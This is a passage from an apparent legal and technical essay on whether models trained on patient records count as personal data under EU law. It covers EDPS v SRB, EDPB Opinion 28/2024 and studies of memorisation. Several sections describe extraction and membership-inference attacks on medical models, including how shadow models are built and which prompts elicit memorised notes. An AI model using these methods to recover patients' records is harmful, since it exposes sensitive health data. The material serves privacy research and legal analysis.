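Chiara thinks the Court explicitly confirmed the relative approach, and another commentary, *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, uses almost the same words. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, disagrees. In its *When data relate to us* (2025), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal and Douwe Korff argue that the ruling "reaffirms, not narrows" the earlier case law. They write that pseudonymised data is still personal data because re-identification is possible, and that identifiability depends on what anyone could reasonably do with the information. They wrote this two weeks after the Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data, which they opposed.

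The claim about pseudonymised data is very hard to reconcile with the judgment. The EDPS had made almost the same argument, and the Court rejected it as unfounded in paragraph 90. The Court stated in paragraph 86 that pseudonymisation may prevent people other than the controller from identifying someone, so that "for them" the person is not identifiable. In paragraph 87, it limited the relevant people to those who have or may have access to the means of identification, which excludes a test based on what "anyone" could do. EDRi also writes that data is personal whenever it describes or affects someone, but that covers only the "relating to" condition. The Court required the person to be identifiable as well.

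EDRi's case is stronger when it argues that the ruling continues earlier case law. The Court presented its conclusion as following from *Breyer*, *Scania*, *IAB Europe* and *OC v Commission*, and even Chiara accepts that it did not depart from existing case law. EDRi is also right, in a limited sense, that protection can follow the data. When data reaches a recipient who can't identify anyone, the original controller still has all its duties, and the data can become personal again when the recipient passes it on.

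Chiara's reading fits the text better, although "explicitly" goes a little too far, because the Court never called its approach relative. It did reject the absolute approach for pseudonymised data, under which the SRB's key would have made the comments personal data for Deloitte as well. Under the resulting relative approach, one has to ask not only what the current holder can do, but also which duty is at issue, whose position matters for that duty, and who might receive the data next.

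### What the Court left open

The Court did not decide whether the comments were personal data for Deloitte. The EDPS had argued that nothing prevented Deloitte from identifying the commenters, but the Court did not need to examine this once it had decided that only the SRB's position mattered. The judgment therefore contains no worked example of pseudonymised data that passes the test. The Court also did not specify how strong the protective measures must be. Chiara expects authorities and courts to settle this case by case.

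The judgment also leaves open whose perspective applies when the recipient is a processor. The EDPS first raised Deloitte's contract with the SRB on appeal, so Spielmann considered the argument inadmissible. Chiara sees two possibilities. The data might not be personal for a processor that can't identify anyone, in which case it would have none of a processor's duties. It might even be able to reuse the data to train algorithms without triggering data protection law, provided that the controller had told people about the reuse. Alternatively, the controller's perspective might apply, because the processor acts for the controller. The EDPB takes the second view in its guidelines, and this seems better because otherwise a hospital could remove coded records from the law's protection just by hiring someone else to handle them.

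The Court also left open who must prove whether data is anonymous. The EDPS argued that a controller must show that it has anonymised the data, because controllers must be able to demonstrate that they comply with the law. The SRB replied that this duty applies only to personal data, and that whether the data was personal was the very point in dispute. The Commission proposed that the authority first produce reasonable evidence that the data is personal, which the controller could then rebut.

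Spielmann briefly addressed the burden of proof in case the judges needed to decide it. The SRB had described how it filtered and grouped the comments, so he thought that if Deloitte's position was the relevant one, the EDPS had to explain why those measures were inadequate. The judges did not decide the point. An authority could at least read the comments and look for details that identified someone. Neither a hospital nor a regulator can do that with a weights file, so whoever has the burden of proof would need other evidence about what the model retains.

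## Do models trained on patient records retain those records?

Some models do. In recent experiments, language models have reproduced passages from clinical notes, and image generators have produced near copies of patients' scans. In other medical models, researchers have found only faint traces of the training records, or none. Inspecting a model's weights rarely shows whether it has retained records, so most of the evidence comes from running models and studying their outputs.

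Memorisation means that a model retains details specific to individual training records, as opposed to general patterns. Researchers often define it by comparing a model trained with a patient's record to one trained without it, and checking whether the two respond differently to that record. Training involves some randomness, so careful studies repeat the comparison with many models.

### Why a model can keep details of one patient

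Training can reduce a model's errors by capturing a pattern that holds for patients in general, such as older people staying in hospital longer. It can also reduce them by fitting a detail of one record, such as the 80-year-old's nine-day stay, which doesn't help with new patients. A model that performs much better on its training records than on new ones is overfitted. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) cites 2018 research linking this gap to the risk of outsiders working out whose data a developer used, and notes that small hospital datasets often lead to heavy memorisation.

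The earlier length-of-stay model, with two weights for 20,000 patients, had almost no room for such details. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with about 9 billion weights on the notes of 26,948 patients. That is roughly 334,000 weights per patient. Most of this capacity presumably holds what the model had already learned from other text, but even a small part of it could hold a lot about each patient.

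Larger models can also reproduce more of the same training text. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested two sizes of the medical language model Meditron. They gave each 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from clinical guidelines in its training data and let it continue the text. The version with 7 billion weights reproduced a run of 30 tokens from the guidelines in about 10% of cases, and the one with 70 billion did so in about 22%.

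Repetition makes memorisation more likely too. Doctors often copy text from one note into the next, so a model may train on the same sentence about a patient many times. Removing exact duplicates only partly solves this. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that a slightly altered copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one.

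Rare cases are also vulnerable. A model can learn to recognise a common illness from thousands of patients, but for a very unusual case it may have only that patient's record to learn from. According to the review *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, language models memorise rare and unique sequences much more than common text, even without overfitting. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* concludes that its image generator had not memorised its training data, but the generated tumours resembled training examples more closely than the generated healthy anatomy did. The paper suggests this is because each tumour has a more distinctive shape and location.

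Repetition and rarity both increase the risk. In medical records they often occur together, because a detail can be unique to one patient and still appear in 20 of that patient's notes.

Stopping training before a model overfits can limit memorisation but can't prevent all of it. Li and colleagues trained a medical version of Llama 3 on hospital records and tested it after each pass through the data. Memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass, while the model's predictions for other patients kept improving until the seventh. Training for three more passes after that raised the share of tests with copied text from 7.5% to 11.6%.

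### Extraction, membership inference and ordinary prediction

Extraction is the recovery of training records or parts of them. Suppose someone gives a model the first lines of a patient's clinical note and the model produces the next paragraph, including an HIV diagnosis. That person has now learned the diagnosis from the patient's own record.

Membership inference is a narrower attack, in which an attacker who already has a record, or much of one, judges from the model's behaviour whether that record was in the training data. If the attack succeeds, the attacker learns that the patient was in the dataset but doesn't recover any of the record's contents.

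A model can also reveal something about a patient without having memorised anything. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a 36-year-old who has a cough and has lost weight. A good model should suggest tuberculosis from these symptoms. If a 36-year-old has only high blood pressure and knee pain, the model should not suggest tuberculosis just because that patient's training record mentioned it. Both suggestions could be correct, but only the second depends on the model having retained the patient's record.

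KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Disclosure* that such inferences are hard to separate from a model's general ability to predict. The with-and-without comparison can help separate them. If a model that has never trained on the patient's data makes the same prediction just as confidently, the prediction comes from patterns in other people's records. Many alarming demonstrations lack this check, so a model's correct guess at a stranger's diagnosis may reflect only general medical knowledge.

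### What a membership test reveals

Models tend to give more confident answers about records they were trained on. An attacker can exploit this by training imitation models on data they control, so that they know which records each one was trained on. They compare how the imitations respond to records that were and weren't in the training data, then look for the same differences in the real model's answers to infer which records it was trained on.

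How much the result reveals depends heavily on what the attacker knew beforehand. Take a test that flags 5% of the people who were in the training data (members) and 0.1% of those who were not. If p is the share of members among the people tested, the probability that a flagged person is a member is

0.05 × p / (0.05 × p + 0.001 × (1 − p))

Suppose the attacker tests 100,000 people, of whom 1% are members. The test flags 50 of the 1,000 members and 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so the probability that a flagged person is a member is 50/149, or about 34%. If half of the 100,000 are members, the same test on the same model flags 2,500 members and 50 non-members, and the probability rises to about 98%. An attacker who knows that someone was treated at the hospital that supplied the training records, in the years they cover, is closer to the second case than one who picks people from the general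 population.

The test can make an attacker nearly certain about the few people it flags, even though it misses 95% of members and so looks weak on average.

How much membership reveals depends on who was in the dataset. If a hospital trained its model on all its patients, membership shows little more than that someone once went there. Ben Glocker of Imperial College London, quoted in Ntumba's article for the college, gives the example of a model that uses blood tests to predict how well immunotherapy will work against cancer. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so an attacker who establishes that a person was in the data learns the diagnosis without extracting anything from the record. Even the 34% result could matter here, because it would mean at least a 34% chance that the flagged person has had cancer.

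Glocker worked on *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, a *Nature* study led by Moritz Knolle that measured this risk for individual patients. The team attacked models based on seven medical datasets. According to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, one dataset contained 21,799 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and another contained 377,110 chest X-rays. For some patients the attacks succeeded almost every time, even where the average result was close to what guessing would achieve.

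Average accuracy can hide an attack's success against a small number of patients. If an attack always gives the right answer for 20 patients and guesses at random for 9,980 others, its overall accuracy is about 50.1%.

The number of highly exposed patients grew substantially with model capacity. Underrepresented groups also faced higher risk, whether patients were grouped by disease, self-reported race, sex, insurance or how the hospital took the images. The study covered only membership inference, so it doesn't show that an attacker could extract these patients' records.

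### Models that classify patients or predict outcomes

Some older methods, including nearest-neighbour models and support vector machines, make training records an integral part of the model (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025, *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*). A nearest-neighbour model predicts what will happen to a new patient by finding the most similar patients in its training data, so it has to store that data. A support vector machine, which draws a boundary between groups such as sick and healthy patients, typically keeps the records closest to the boundary. However, the simplest support vector machines can be reduced to one weight per measurement, after which the file no longer needs the records. When a model file does contain records, the recipient can read them by opening the file.

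Small regressions are at the other end of the range. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) compared a small regression with two other types of model on the same emergency department records. The researchers trained 200 models of each type, each on the data of a random half of the patients, so every patient was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from the rest. For each patient, they tested whether the models trained with that patient's data made significantly different predictions from those trained without it. They tested this on the records used in training and on later records of the same patients, which no model was trained on.

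| Type of model | Training records with a detectable effect | Later records with a detectable effect | Largest change in a predicted probability for a later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.77% | 0.04% | 1.2 percentage points |
| Neural network (tabular ResNet) | 3.61% | 0.12% | 10.2 percentage points |
| Random forest | 93.53% | 2.25% | 16.7 percentage points |

The random forest, an older method than the neural network, memorised by far the most. It combines many decision trees, each of which sorts patients into smaller and smaller groups. Some final groups may contain only a few people, which probably explains why a single patient can affect the prediction so noticeably. The researchers had tuned all three types of model to work well on new patients, so careless training does not explain the memorisation.

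The figure of 93.53% shows that nearly every record left some trace in the predictions, but not that the trace was large enough for an attacker to recognise the patient. With 100 models on each side of the comparison, the researchers could detect very small differences, whereas someone who downloads a model normally has one copy and nothing to compare it with.

For ECGs and chest X-rays, Knolle and colleagues again found that training a model on a patient's old records could change its predictions about new ones. In some cases the average predicted probability of a condition moved by more than 70 percentage points. In one ECG dataset, they detected effects on recordings made over 25 years after the patient's last training record. When patients came back with a new illness, models trained on their earlier records were more likely to miss it. The records had no names attached, but a person's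 heartbeat or chest apparently stays similar enough over time to affect the model's predictions.

Models that classify text can also leak membership. *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records* describes an attack on an overfitted model that classified oncologists' notes. The attack had an AUROC of 0.71. AUROC is the probability that an attack gives a randomly chosen member of the training data a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers also tried to train a "student" model on the first model's answers to questions about other hospital records, so that the student never saw the original notes. The student failed to learn from the overfitted model and gave nearly the same answer every time. The attack scored 0.55 on it, which is consistent with guessing but is poor evidence that a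 useful student would be safe.

### Models that generate health records

Some newer models treat a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures. They predict the next code from the previous ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. They can forecast a patient's future this way, but someone could also enter the start of a real history and see whether the model continues it correctly.

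Tonekaboni and colleagues ran six tests on such a model, EHRMamba2, which was trained on MIMIC-IV, a widely used database of hospital records with direct identifiers removed. In one test, they removed the codes for sensitive diagnoses from the prompt and measured how well the model predicted those diagnoses. Given only basic details such as age, its AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.62 for infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness. With the first 50 codes of a patient's history, the scores rose to between 0.72 and 0.75. This improvement doesn't prove memorisation, because a doctor would also make better guesses after reading more of the history.

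The other tests mostly found little evidence that the model had retained patient records. A membership test on 10,000 samples found no statistically significant difference between patients in the training data and others. Attempts to predict sensitive diagnoses from the model's internal representations of patients did no better than chance. Where the model reproduced a patient's history most closely, the matching codes were mainly for routine laboratory tests with normal results.

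A few cases looked more worrying. One prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had gone to the emergency department and left soon afterwards. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations, although the prompt didn't mention alcohol. The researchers flagged such cases and changed the patient's age to see whether the prediction depended on that person. In the examples they show, predictions stayed similar for nearby ages, which suggests that the model was relying on a general pattern. A doctor might also wonder about alcohol after repeated falls. It is hard to say more without a comparison model that had never trained on this patient.

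Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) used better comparisons in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained a model with 49.5 million weights on the records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients, or about 217 weights per patient, and held back other patients' records for testing. In one experiment, they gave the model part of a patient's history and had it generate the next 100 codes. At best, it reproduced only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more of the patient's actual codes for training patients than for held-back patients.

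They then tested for depression diagnoses, using 300 training patients and 300 others with the diagnosis. They gave the model just enough of each history to distinguish that patient from everyone in the training data. The version that performed best on new patients mentioned depression in 16.4% of its continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others, so it revealed nothing extra about the patients it had trained on. The researchers caution that their prompts were short and that the diagnosis sometimes came too late in the record for the generated text to reach it.

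The most informative experiment used random labels. The researchers added a random A or B to the end of each patient's history and trained another model on the altered records. Medical knowledge can't help predict a random label, so any success on the training patients had to come from memorisation. The model's score on those patients rose from 0.512 early in training to a peak of 0.549, while its score on other patients stayed at about 0.5. The model had retained something about individual patients, but too little to recover most labels reliably.

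To check that the test could detect strong memorisation, the researchers overfitted a model on just 1,000 patients. That model recovered the training patients' labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance for everyone else. A model trained on health records can therefore retain a great deal or very little, depending on how many patients the data covers and how the developer trains it.

### Image generators

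Hospitals might want to share artificial scans instead of real ones, to help researchers without exposing patients. This only works if the artificial scans aren't copies of real ones. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained diffusion models on CT scans of coronary arteries, MRI scans of knees and brains, and X-rays. These models learn to turn random noise into an image step by step. The researchers generated as many artificial images as there were training images, then used another model to search for copies, including rotated or flipped ones.

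On average, the search found copies of 37.2% of the training images, and 68.7% of the artificial images were copies. The second figure is higher because a generator can copy the same scan many times. Some of the images counted as copies were fairly loose matches. Two experts each examined 50 of the supposed X-ray copies. Each rejected six. One considered six to be exact apart from changes such as rotation or brightness, and the other considered 13 to be. They judged the rest to be copies with small structural differences, such as missing blood vessels. The coronary scan copies were closer matches. Of 25 copies, one expert considered 16 to be exact in the same sense, and the other considered 22 to be.

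The search reported copies of 32.6% of the real training X-rays, but it also falsely reported copies of 5.9% of X-rays that the generator had never trained on. The gap is large enough to show that the generator had copied patients' X-rays. The researchers then trained another generator on randomly flipped and slightly rotated images, a standard way to make a small dataset more varied. The share of apparently copied X-rays fell to 5.6%, about the same as the false alarm rate, so the search could no longer show how many real copies remained, if any. Flipping and rotating made little difference for the coronary scans, where copying fell only from 40.5% to 36.0% with one of the generators.

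Using more training images reduced the share that the generator copied, but not the number. The search found copies of about 2,700 X-rays when the generator was trained on 5,000, and about 3,500 when it was trained on 20,000. Although some of this increase may be false alarms, which also became more common as the researchers produced more artificial images, a lower percentage doesn't necessarily mean that fewer patients are affected.

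Another image generator, a generative adversarial network, produced reasonably good X-rays, and the very few flagged as copies were false alarms. A third method copied large shares of the MRI and CT scans but produced X-rays too poor to resemble any patient's. Overall, radiologists preferred the images from the better of the diffusion models, so a developer who wants the most realistic scans may choose a method that copies more.

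### Language models trained on clinical notes

Early studies of clinical language models were fairly reassuring. In 2021, Lehman and colleagues tried to recover patients' names and conditions from versions of the language model BERT trained on hospital notes. Their simple methods failed to extract meaningful information, according to Ronaghi and colleagues. BERT fills in missing words, whereas the models that hospitals and researchers now adapt are far larger and write whole passages, so the 2021 result is weak evidence about them.

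Li and colleagues used 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospital system to train Llama 3, a general language model with 8 billion weights, to diagnose diseases. The training improved its diagnoses but also led it to repeat parts of the records. When the researchers gave it the first 500 tokens of a record, it reproduced a run of 30 tokens from the rest in 28% of cases. The original Llama 3, which had not trained on these records, did so in 7%, presumably because medical notes contain many standard phrases. When given only 50 tokens, the trained model did so in 2.3% of cases and the original in none.

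Across 10,000 outputs, the trained model reproduced 3,192 pieces of identifying information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names may have been doctors' rather than patients', since clinical notes contain both. The researchers checked 200 outputs by hand and found 30 identifiers that their automatic detection tool had missed, along with 98 other sensitive details, such as substance abuse and family circumstances. Hospitals therefore may not be able to make notes safe for training just by using similar software to remove identifiers.

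An attacker in that experiment would have needed the beginning of the patient's record. Ronaghi and colleagues tested what an attacker could learn with less information. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 notes from small family practices in the United States, with names left in, and prompted it with different amounts of information about a patient. They checked whether it revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, HIV and abortion. To separate memorisation from ordinary prediction, they compared patients in the training data with similar patients outside it.

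| What the attacker knows | Average AUROC for patients in the training data | Advantage over similar patients outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| The same details and the patient's name | 0.568 | 0.020 |
| The same details, name and some medications | 0.593 | 0.024 |
| Name, date of birth, date of last visit, doctor and practice location | 0.739 | 0.223 |

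A stranger with only public information would have learned almost nothing. The details in the last row, however, elicit memorised text because they appear together at the top of the notes. A relative could find most of them in an appointment reminder, and billing staff see them every day. With these details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one passage copied from the patient's real notes, and those passages came from an average of 2.8 different notes. The scores were highest for abortion (0.91) and HIV (0.82).

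These figures need qualification. The researchers calculated the scores only from outputs that mentioned the diagnosis. For HIV and abortion, that was about a third of outputs on average across the prompts. In the last row, 36% of the copied text was standard wording such as "negative for chest pain", which reveals little about anyone. The researchers chose training patients with at least one of the sensitive diagnoses, and they tested the model without the further training that developers use to turn such models into chatbots. That training might suppress copying or make the model more willing to answer intrusive questions.

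The calculation about membership also applies here. Given appointment details, the model was right every time it attributed HIV to a patient. But nearly half of the test patients had HIV, compared with about 1% of patients in the training data. A false alarm rate of 1% could easily have gone unnoticed among the hundred or so test patients without HIV. In a population where only 1% have the disease, the same rate would wrongly attribute HIV to a substantial number of people.

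These results contrast strikingly with the weak results of Stibbe and colleagues, but the two experiments differed in many ways. The language model had about 180 times as many weights and trained on far fewer patients. Its training text included names and repeated passages, whereas the health-record model trained on standardised codes with names and exact dates removed. The health-record model was prompted with the start of a medical history, and the language model with details that pointed directly to one person. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time on the same patients, so it isn't known how much of the leakage would disappear if a hospital removed the names but kept the large model and the free text.

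## Can a file of numbers count as information about a patient?

A model may reproduce a passage from a patient's notes even though nobody could find that passage by opening its weights file. Lawyers disagree about what this means for the "relating to" condition. Some think the file contains only general patterns, and that personal data first appears when the model produces an answer about a person. Others think the file already contains the patient's information, in a format people can't read.

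If the first view is right, the hospital's weights file is not personal data, no matter who holds it or what they could find out. The relative approach in *Breyer* and *EDPS v SRB* matters only if the file can relate to patients.

### The Hamburg argument

The best-known defence of the first view is *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from the HmbBfDI, the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg. It covers only large language models, and only the model itself, not the other parts of a chatbot, such as its interface, filters and any database or web search. The authority accepted that a chatbot's answers can contain personal data, but argued that storing the model does not involve processing personal data.

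The HmbBfDI's argument starts with how language models handle text. Before training, software splits the text into tokens and turns each one into a number. The German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") becomes eight tokens, including "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", so the model does not contain the name as a unit. During training, the model learns how tokens relate to each other. For example, "ller" may be more likely after "Mü" than "he", which would form "Mühe" ("effort"). According to the authority, this process loses references to specific people and keeps only general patterns. The model then generates each answer afresh instead of looking it up. The authority also rejected a comparison with encryption, because a key restores an encrypted text exactly, while no key restores all of a model's training data.

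The legal part draws on the CJEU's earlier cases about IP addresses, exam answers, vehicle numbers and consent strings. The HmbBfDI concluded that each of these had a "targeted association" with a particular person or that person's property. Neither a fragment like "Mü" nor the likelihood that "ller" will follow it has such an association. On this reasoning, the weights fail the "relating to" condition whether or not the holder can identify anyone, so even the hospital, which still has the original records, could treat the file as non-personal.

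The authority then addressed experiments in which models had output their training data. Some matches could be coincidences, and an attacker could rule this out only with the original training data, which developers rarely publish in full. Attacks also take expertise and money. One study spent only $200 on an attack, but the authority objected that this covered 25 million queries and not the experts' time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Bypassing a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany. Under paragraph 46 of *Breyer*, extraction might therefore not count as a means of identification.

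Businesses had good reason to like the Hamburg view. According to a commentary on LexBlog, it removed awkward questions, such as what a request to delete someone's data could mean for a model. Under this view, people can make such requests about a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not about the model.

### Problems with the argument

By the same reasoning about tokens, a printed hospital record would contain no information about a patient, because no single letter in it is about the patient. The information is in how the letters are arranged. The HmbBfDI could reply that a model keeps only likelihoods, not the arrangement. But if someone enters Mia Müller's name and date of birth, and the model continues with her actual diagnosis because it trained on her notes, the likelihoods have preserved something about her. The family-practice model that Ronaghi and colleagues tested behaved much like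 this when they entered patients' appointment details.

"Targeted association" is also narrower than the CJEU's test. The HmbBfDI treated the exam answers in *Nowak* as information about the candidate because their purpose was to assess him. But information can relate to a person through its content alone, as the Court confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* a year after the Hamburg paper.

The argument about effort is better, but it works for only some holders. A stranger querying a well-guarded chatbot may have no realistic way to extract records or check them. But the hospital has the training data and can check easily, and the company with the weights can run the model without any filters the hospital put around its own version. A patient's sister may recognise a true detail without seeing any records. This part of the paper therefore depends on what each holder can do, which the authority had just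 argued was irrelevant.

### The EDPB's answer

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data, noting that national authorities had no common position. In December the EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such models cannot always be considered anonymous, and that authorities have to assess each one individually.

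According to the EDPB, a model cannot be anonymous if its developers built it to give out information about the people in its training data. Its examples are a model fine-tuned to imitate someone's voice and one meant to answer questions about a specific person using personal data from its training. A model that hospital staff use to ask about individual patients' histories would also fall into this category if it had learned those histories in training.

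Most diagnostic models are meant to draw conclusions about new patients, but the EDPB considers that information from the training data may still be "absorbed" in their parameters. That information may be obtainable from the model even if it looks nothing like the original. The EDPB adds that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection, as long as software can bring it out. This directly answers the Hamburg argument about tokens.

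For such a model to be anonymous, two things must both be so unlikely as to be insignificant, taking into account the means reasonably likely to be used:

- someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, including by drawing conclusions that are only probable;
- someone obtains such personal data through queries, whether they meant to or not.

The company has the weights and could try to extract patient data from them directly, while the clinic can only send queries. A filter that blocks answers containing names might protect patients from the clinic. The EDPB notes that such measures may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model, so the hospital could not rely on the filter once it had given the company the file.

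The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average is not enough if a few patients are badly exposed. Knolle's *Nature* study found this pattern in several medical datasets.

It is less clear what counts as obtaining a training patient's data through a query. Suppose a doctor enters the age and symptoms of a woman whose records were in the training data, and the model suggests diabetes, as it would have done without her records. The answer is about her, and the EDPB at one point requires evidence that no output relates to the people in the training data. Read literally, this would make almost every useful diagnostic model personal data, since doctors can always enter the symptoms of someone whose records were used in training. The EDPB probably meant only information that the model gives because it was trained on her records. Comparing its answers with those of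 a model trained without her records would show whether they depend on those records, but the opinion does not mention such a comparison.

The EDPB also thinks the result might differ between a model that anyone can download and one that only a company's employees can use, because outsiders would have different means of obtaining the data. This view is close to the relative approach, though authorities must also consider unintended third parties who might gain access. The opinion came nine months before the judgment in *EDPS v SRB*.

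The EDPB's opinion applies to medical models, but it expressly leaves out any analysis of Article 9, the GDPR's rule on special categories of data, which include health data. The EDPB only recalled a 2023 judgment, *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. Under that judgment, if someone collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at that point, the ban in Article 9 covers the whole set unless an exemption applies. The EDPB wants authorities to take this into account for AI models but doesn't explain how. Nobody can cleanly separate a patient's diagnosis from the general medical knowledge in a set of weights, so one could argue that a single recoverable diagnosis brings the whole file under Article 9. However, the judgment was about collecting data, and applying it to a trained model would extend it considerably.

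The opinion also bears on who must prove anonymity, a question *EDPS v SRB* left open. If an authority cannot confirm that a developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The SRB objected that this duty applies only to personal data. That objection is weaker for a hospital that trains a model, because the training involved personal data. Still, a hospital's failure to document its work does not make the weights personal data.

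### What national authorities say

The HmbBfDI no longer defends its paper. *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (Pesch, 2025), a law professor's submission to a German consultation, reports that the authority expressly gave up its view at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. Pesch attributes this to two independent sources. The authority's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, confirms that the EDPB's opinion replaces the Hamburg theses and that the authority now applies the opinion. The report does not explain what was wrong with the theses. The authority still compares the model to an engine and the complete system to a vehicle, and considers that the risks to people come mainly from the complete system.

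The authority applied this emphasis in its review of LLMoin, an AI assistant for public administration, which it finished in October 2025. It found that the system's filters and built-in instructions were enough to limit the extraction of personal data, given that only a restricted group of staff could use it. Assessing such safeguards is a sensible way to judge a query service, but it doesn't help classify a weights file that the hospital gives to someone else.

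The Danish authority took a position similar to Hamburg's in October 2023, as the HmbBfDI reports in a footnote. The Danish authority compared a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only aggregated results and conclusions. The comparison fits the length-of-stay model with two weights well, but it fits poorly if a model has kept one patient's details. Such a model is like a table of averages in which one cell covers a single patient and so reveals that patient's own value.

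Other German authorities have tended towards the opposite view. Baden-Württemberg's data protection authority noted in October 2024 that a person may be identifiable from data coded as numbers, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), stated when opening its consultation that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. Two members of its staff, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), deliberately used a wider definition of memorisation in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, which includes reproducing the meaning of the training data. Under that definition, a model that describes a patient's illness from its training data in new words has also memorised it.

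### Models as pseudonymised data

Veale, Binns and Edwards made an early case for treating some models as personal data in *Algorithms that remember* (2018). They relied on membership inference and on model inversion, in which an attacker who knows some facts about a person uses the model to infer others. If such attacks work, turning records into a model is not a one-way process. Nolte and colleagues cite them for a comparison between such models and pseudonymised data, with the facts the attacker already knows serving as the key.

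The comparison with coded records answers Hamburg's point that no key restores all the training data, because an attacker may only want one patient's diagnosis. But it supports a weaker conclusion than Nolte and colleagues drew in March 2025, because they assumed that pseudonymised data is personal data whoever holds it. The CJEU rejected that assumption six months later in *EDPS v SRB*. If weights are like coded records, their status depends on whether the holder has or can get the additional facts.

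Nolte and colleagues' argument about format has held up better. A digital photo is a file of numbers that nobody can read without software, yet it is personal data if it shows an identifiable person. They also compare training to making a ZIP file, which is smaller than the original but keeps the essential details. The comparison goes too far as a general description, because unpacking a ZIP file restores the whole original and running a model does not.

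They also tried to change what a model retained about a real person. GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, completed a sentence about the surname of the US president with "Trump". After they edited some of the weights, the model gave the replacement name they had chosen, and its answer to an unrelated question stayed the same. But it still gave the old answer when a question about the president was worded differently. Changing the weights changed the first answer, so some information about the person was evidently in them, but it was not all in one place. However, a president's name appears in an enormous amount of text, so we can infer little from this example about a patient whose notes exist only in one hospital.

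Nolte and colleagues claim only that some language models are personal data. But they describe the EDPB's standard as stricter than it is. They say it requires that nobody can single out a person, link data about them or infer anything about them from the model. Under the EDPB's standard, data that passes these three tests may be anonymous, and data that fails one needs a thorough evaluation of the risk of identification.

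Pesch goes further for publicly available general-purpose language models. Researchers constantly try to extract personal data from them and often succeed, so it is very likely that someone will identify at least some of the people in the training data. Users can sometimes do it by asking "Who is ...?". Pesch is more cautious about models that a company or public body has fine-tuned on its own files, where the risk depends on the files used and may be low.

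Developers of medical models often start from a general language model and train it further on patient notes. The resulting weights could be personal data because they contain facts about politicians and authors from the web, even if they retain nothing about any patient. Proving that the file is personal data would therefore not necessarily prove that it is health data about those patients, and a patient who wants to rely on the GDPR would still have to show that the file relates to them.

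Pesch also thinks the debate has concentrated too much on extraction. Language models generate false statements about real people, and false information about a person can also be personal data. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses such a model, but it is a less convincing argument that the weights are personal data, because a model can generate a false diagnosis for someone who was never in its training data when a user types in their name.

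Stalla-Bourdillon and Rossi (2025), in *A critical assessment of EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, respond to critics who find the opinion vague. They argue that the EDPB "had no choice" but to reject the claim that storing a machine learning model never involves processing personal data. A single model from which one patient's record can be recovered is enough to refute that claim, and the nearest-neighbour models described earlier contain such records openly. It is much harder to say which other models contain recoverable records, and the critics have a point that the opinion is vague about this.

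KC and colleagues consider memorisation a form of processing that needs a legal justification from the start, even if no one has yet extracted the information. In their view, the harm grows as the information becomes easier to reach. They accept that a model need not keep the information as a separate record, which makes it hard to correct or delete. That difficulty partly explains the appeal of the Hamburg view, but it affects how patients can enforce their rights, not whether the model contains their information.

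### Is a model a function or a record?

Industry bodies object that a model is the wrong kind of thing to be personal data. The German digital association Bitkom (2025) argued in the same consultation that models are not databases, because storing data means keeping it so that someone can retrieve it in its original format. BVDW (2025), which represents Germany's digital economy, described language models as mathematical systems that abstract statistical patterns from their training data. The strongest form of the objection is that a model is a function that calculates an output from an input. It gives an answer for every possible patient, including people who don't exist, whereas a record is about one person and its contents don't depend on the query.

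The trouble is that a function can contain records. Suppose the hospital trains a length-of-stay model on only three patients, aged 40, 60 and 80, who stayed 2, 3 and 9 days. This function fits them perfectly:

predicted days = 0.00625 × age² − 0.575 × age + 15

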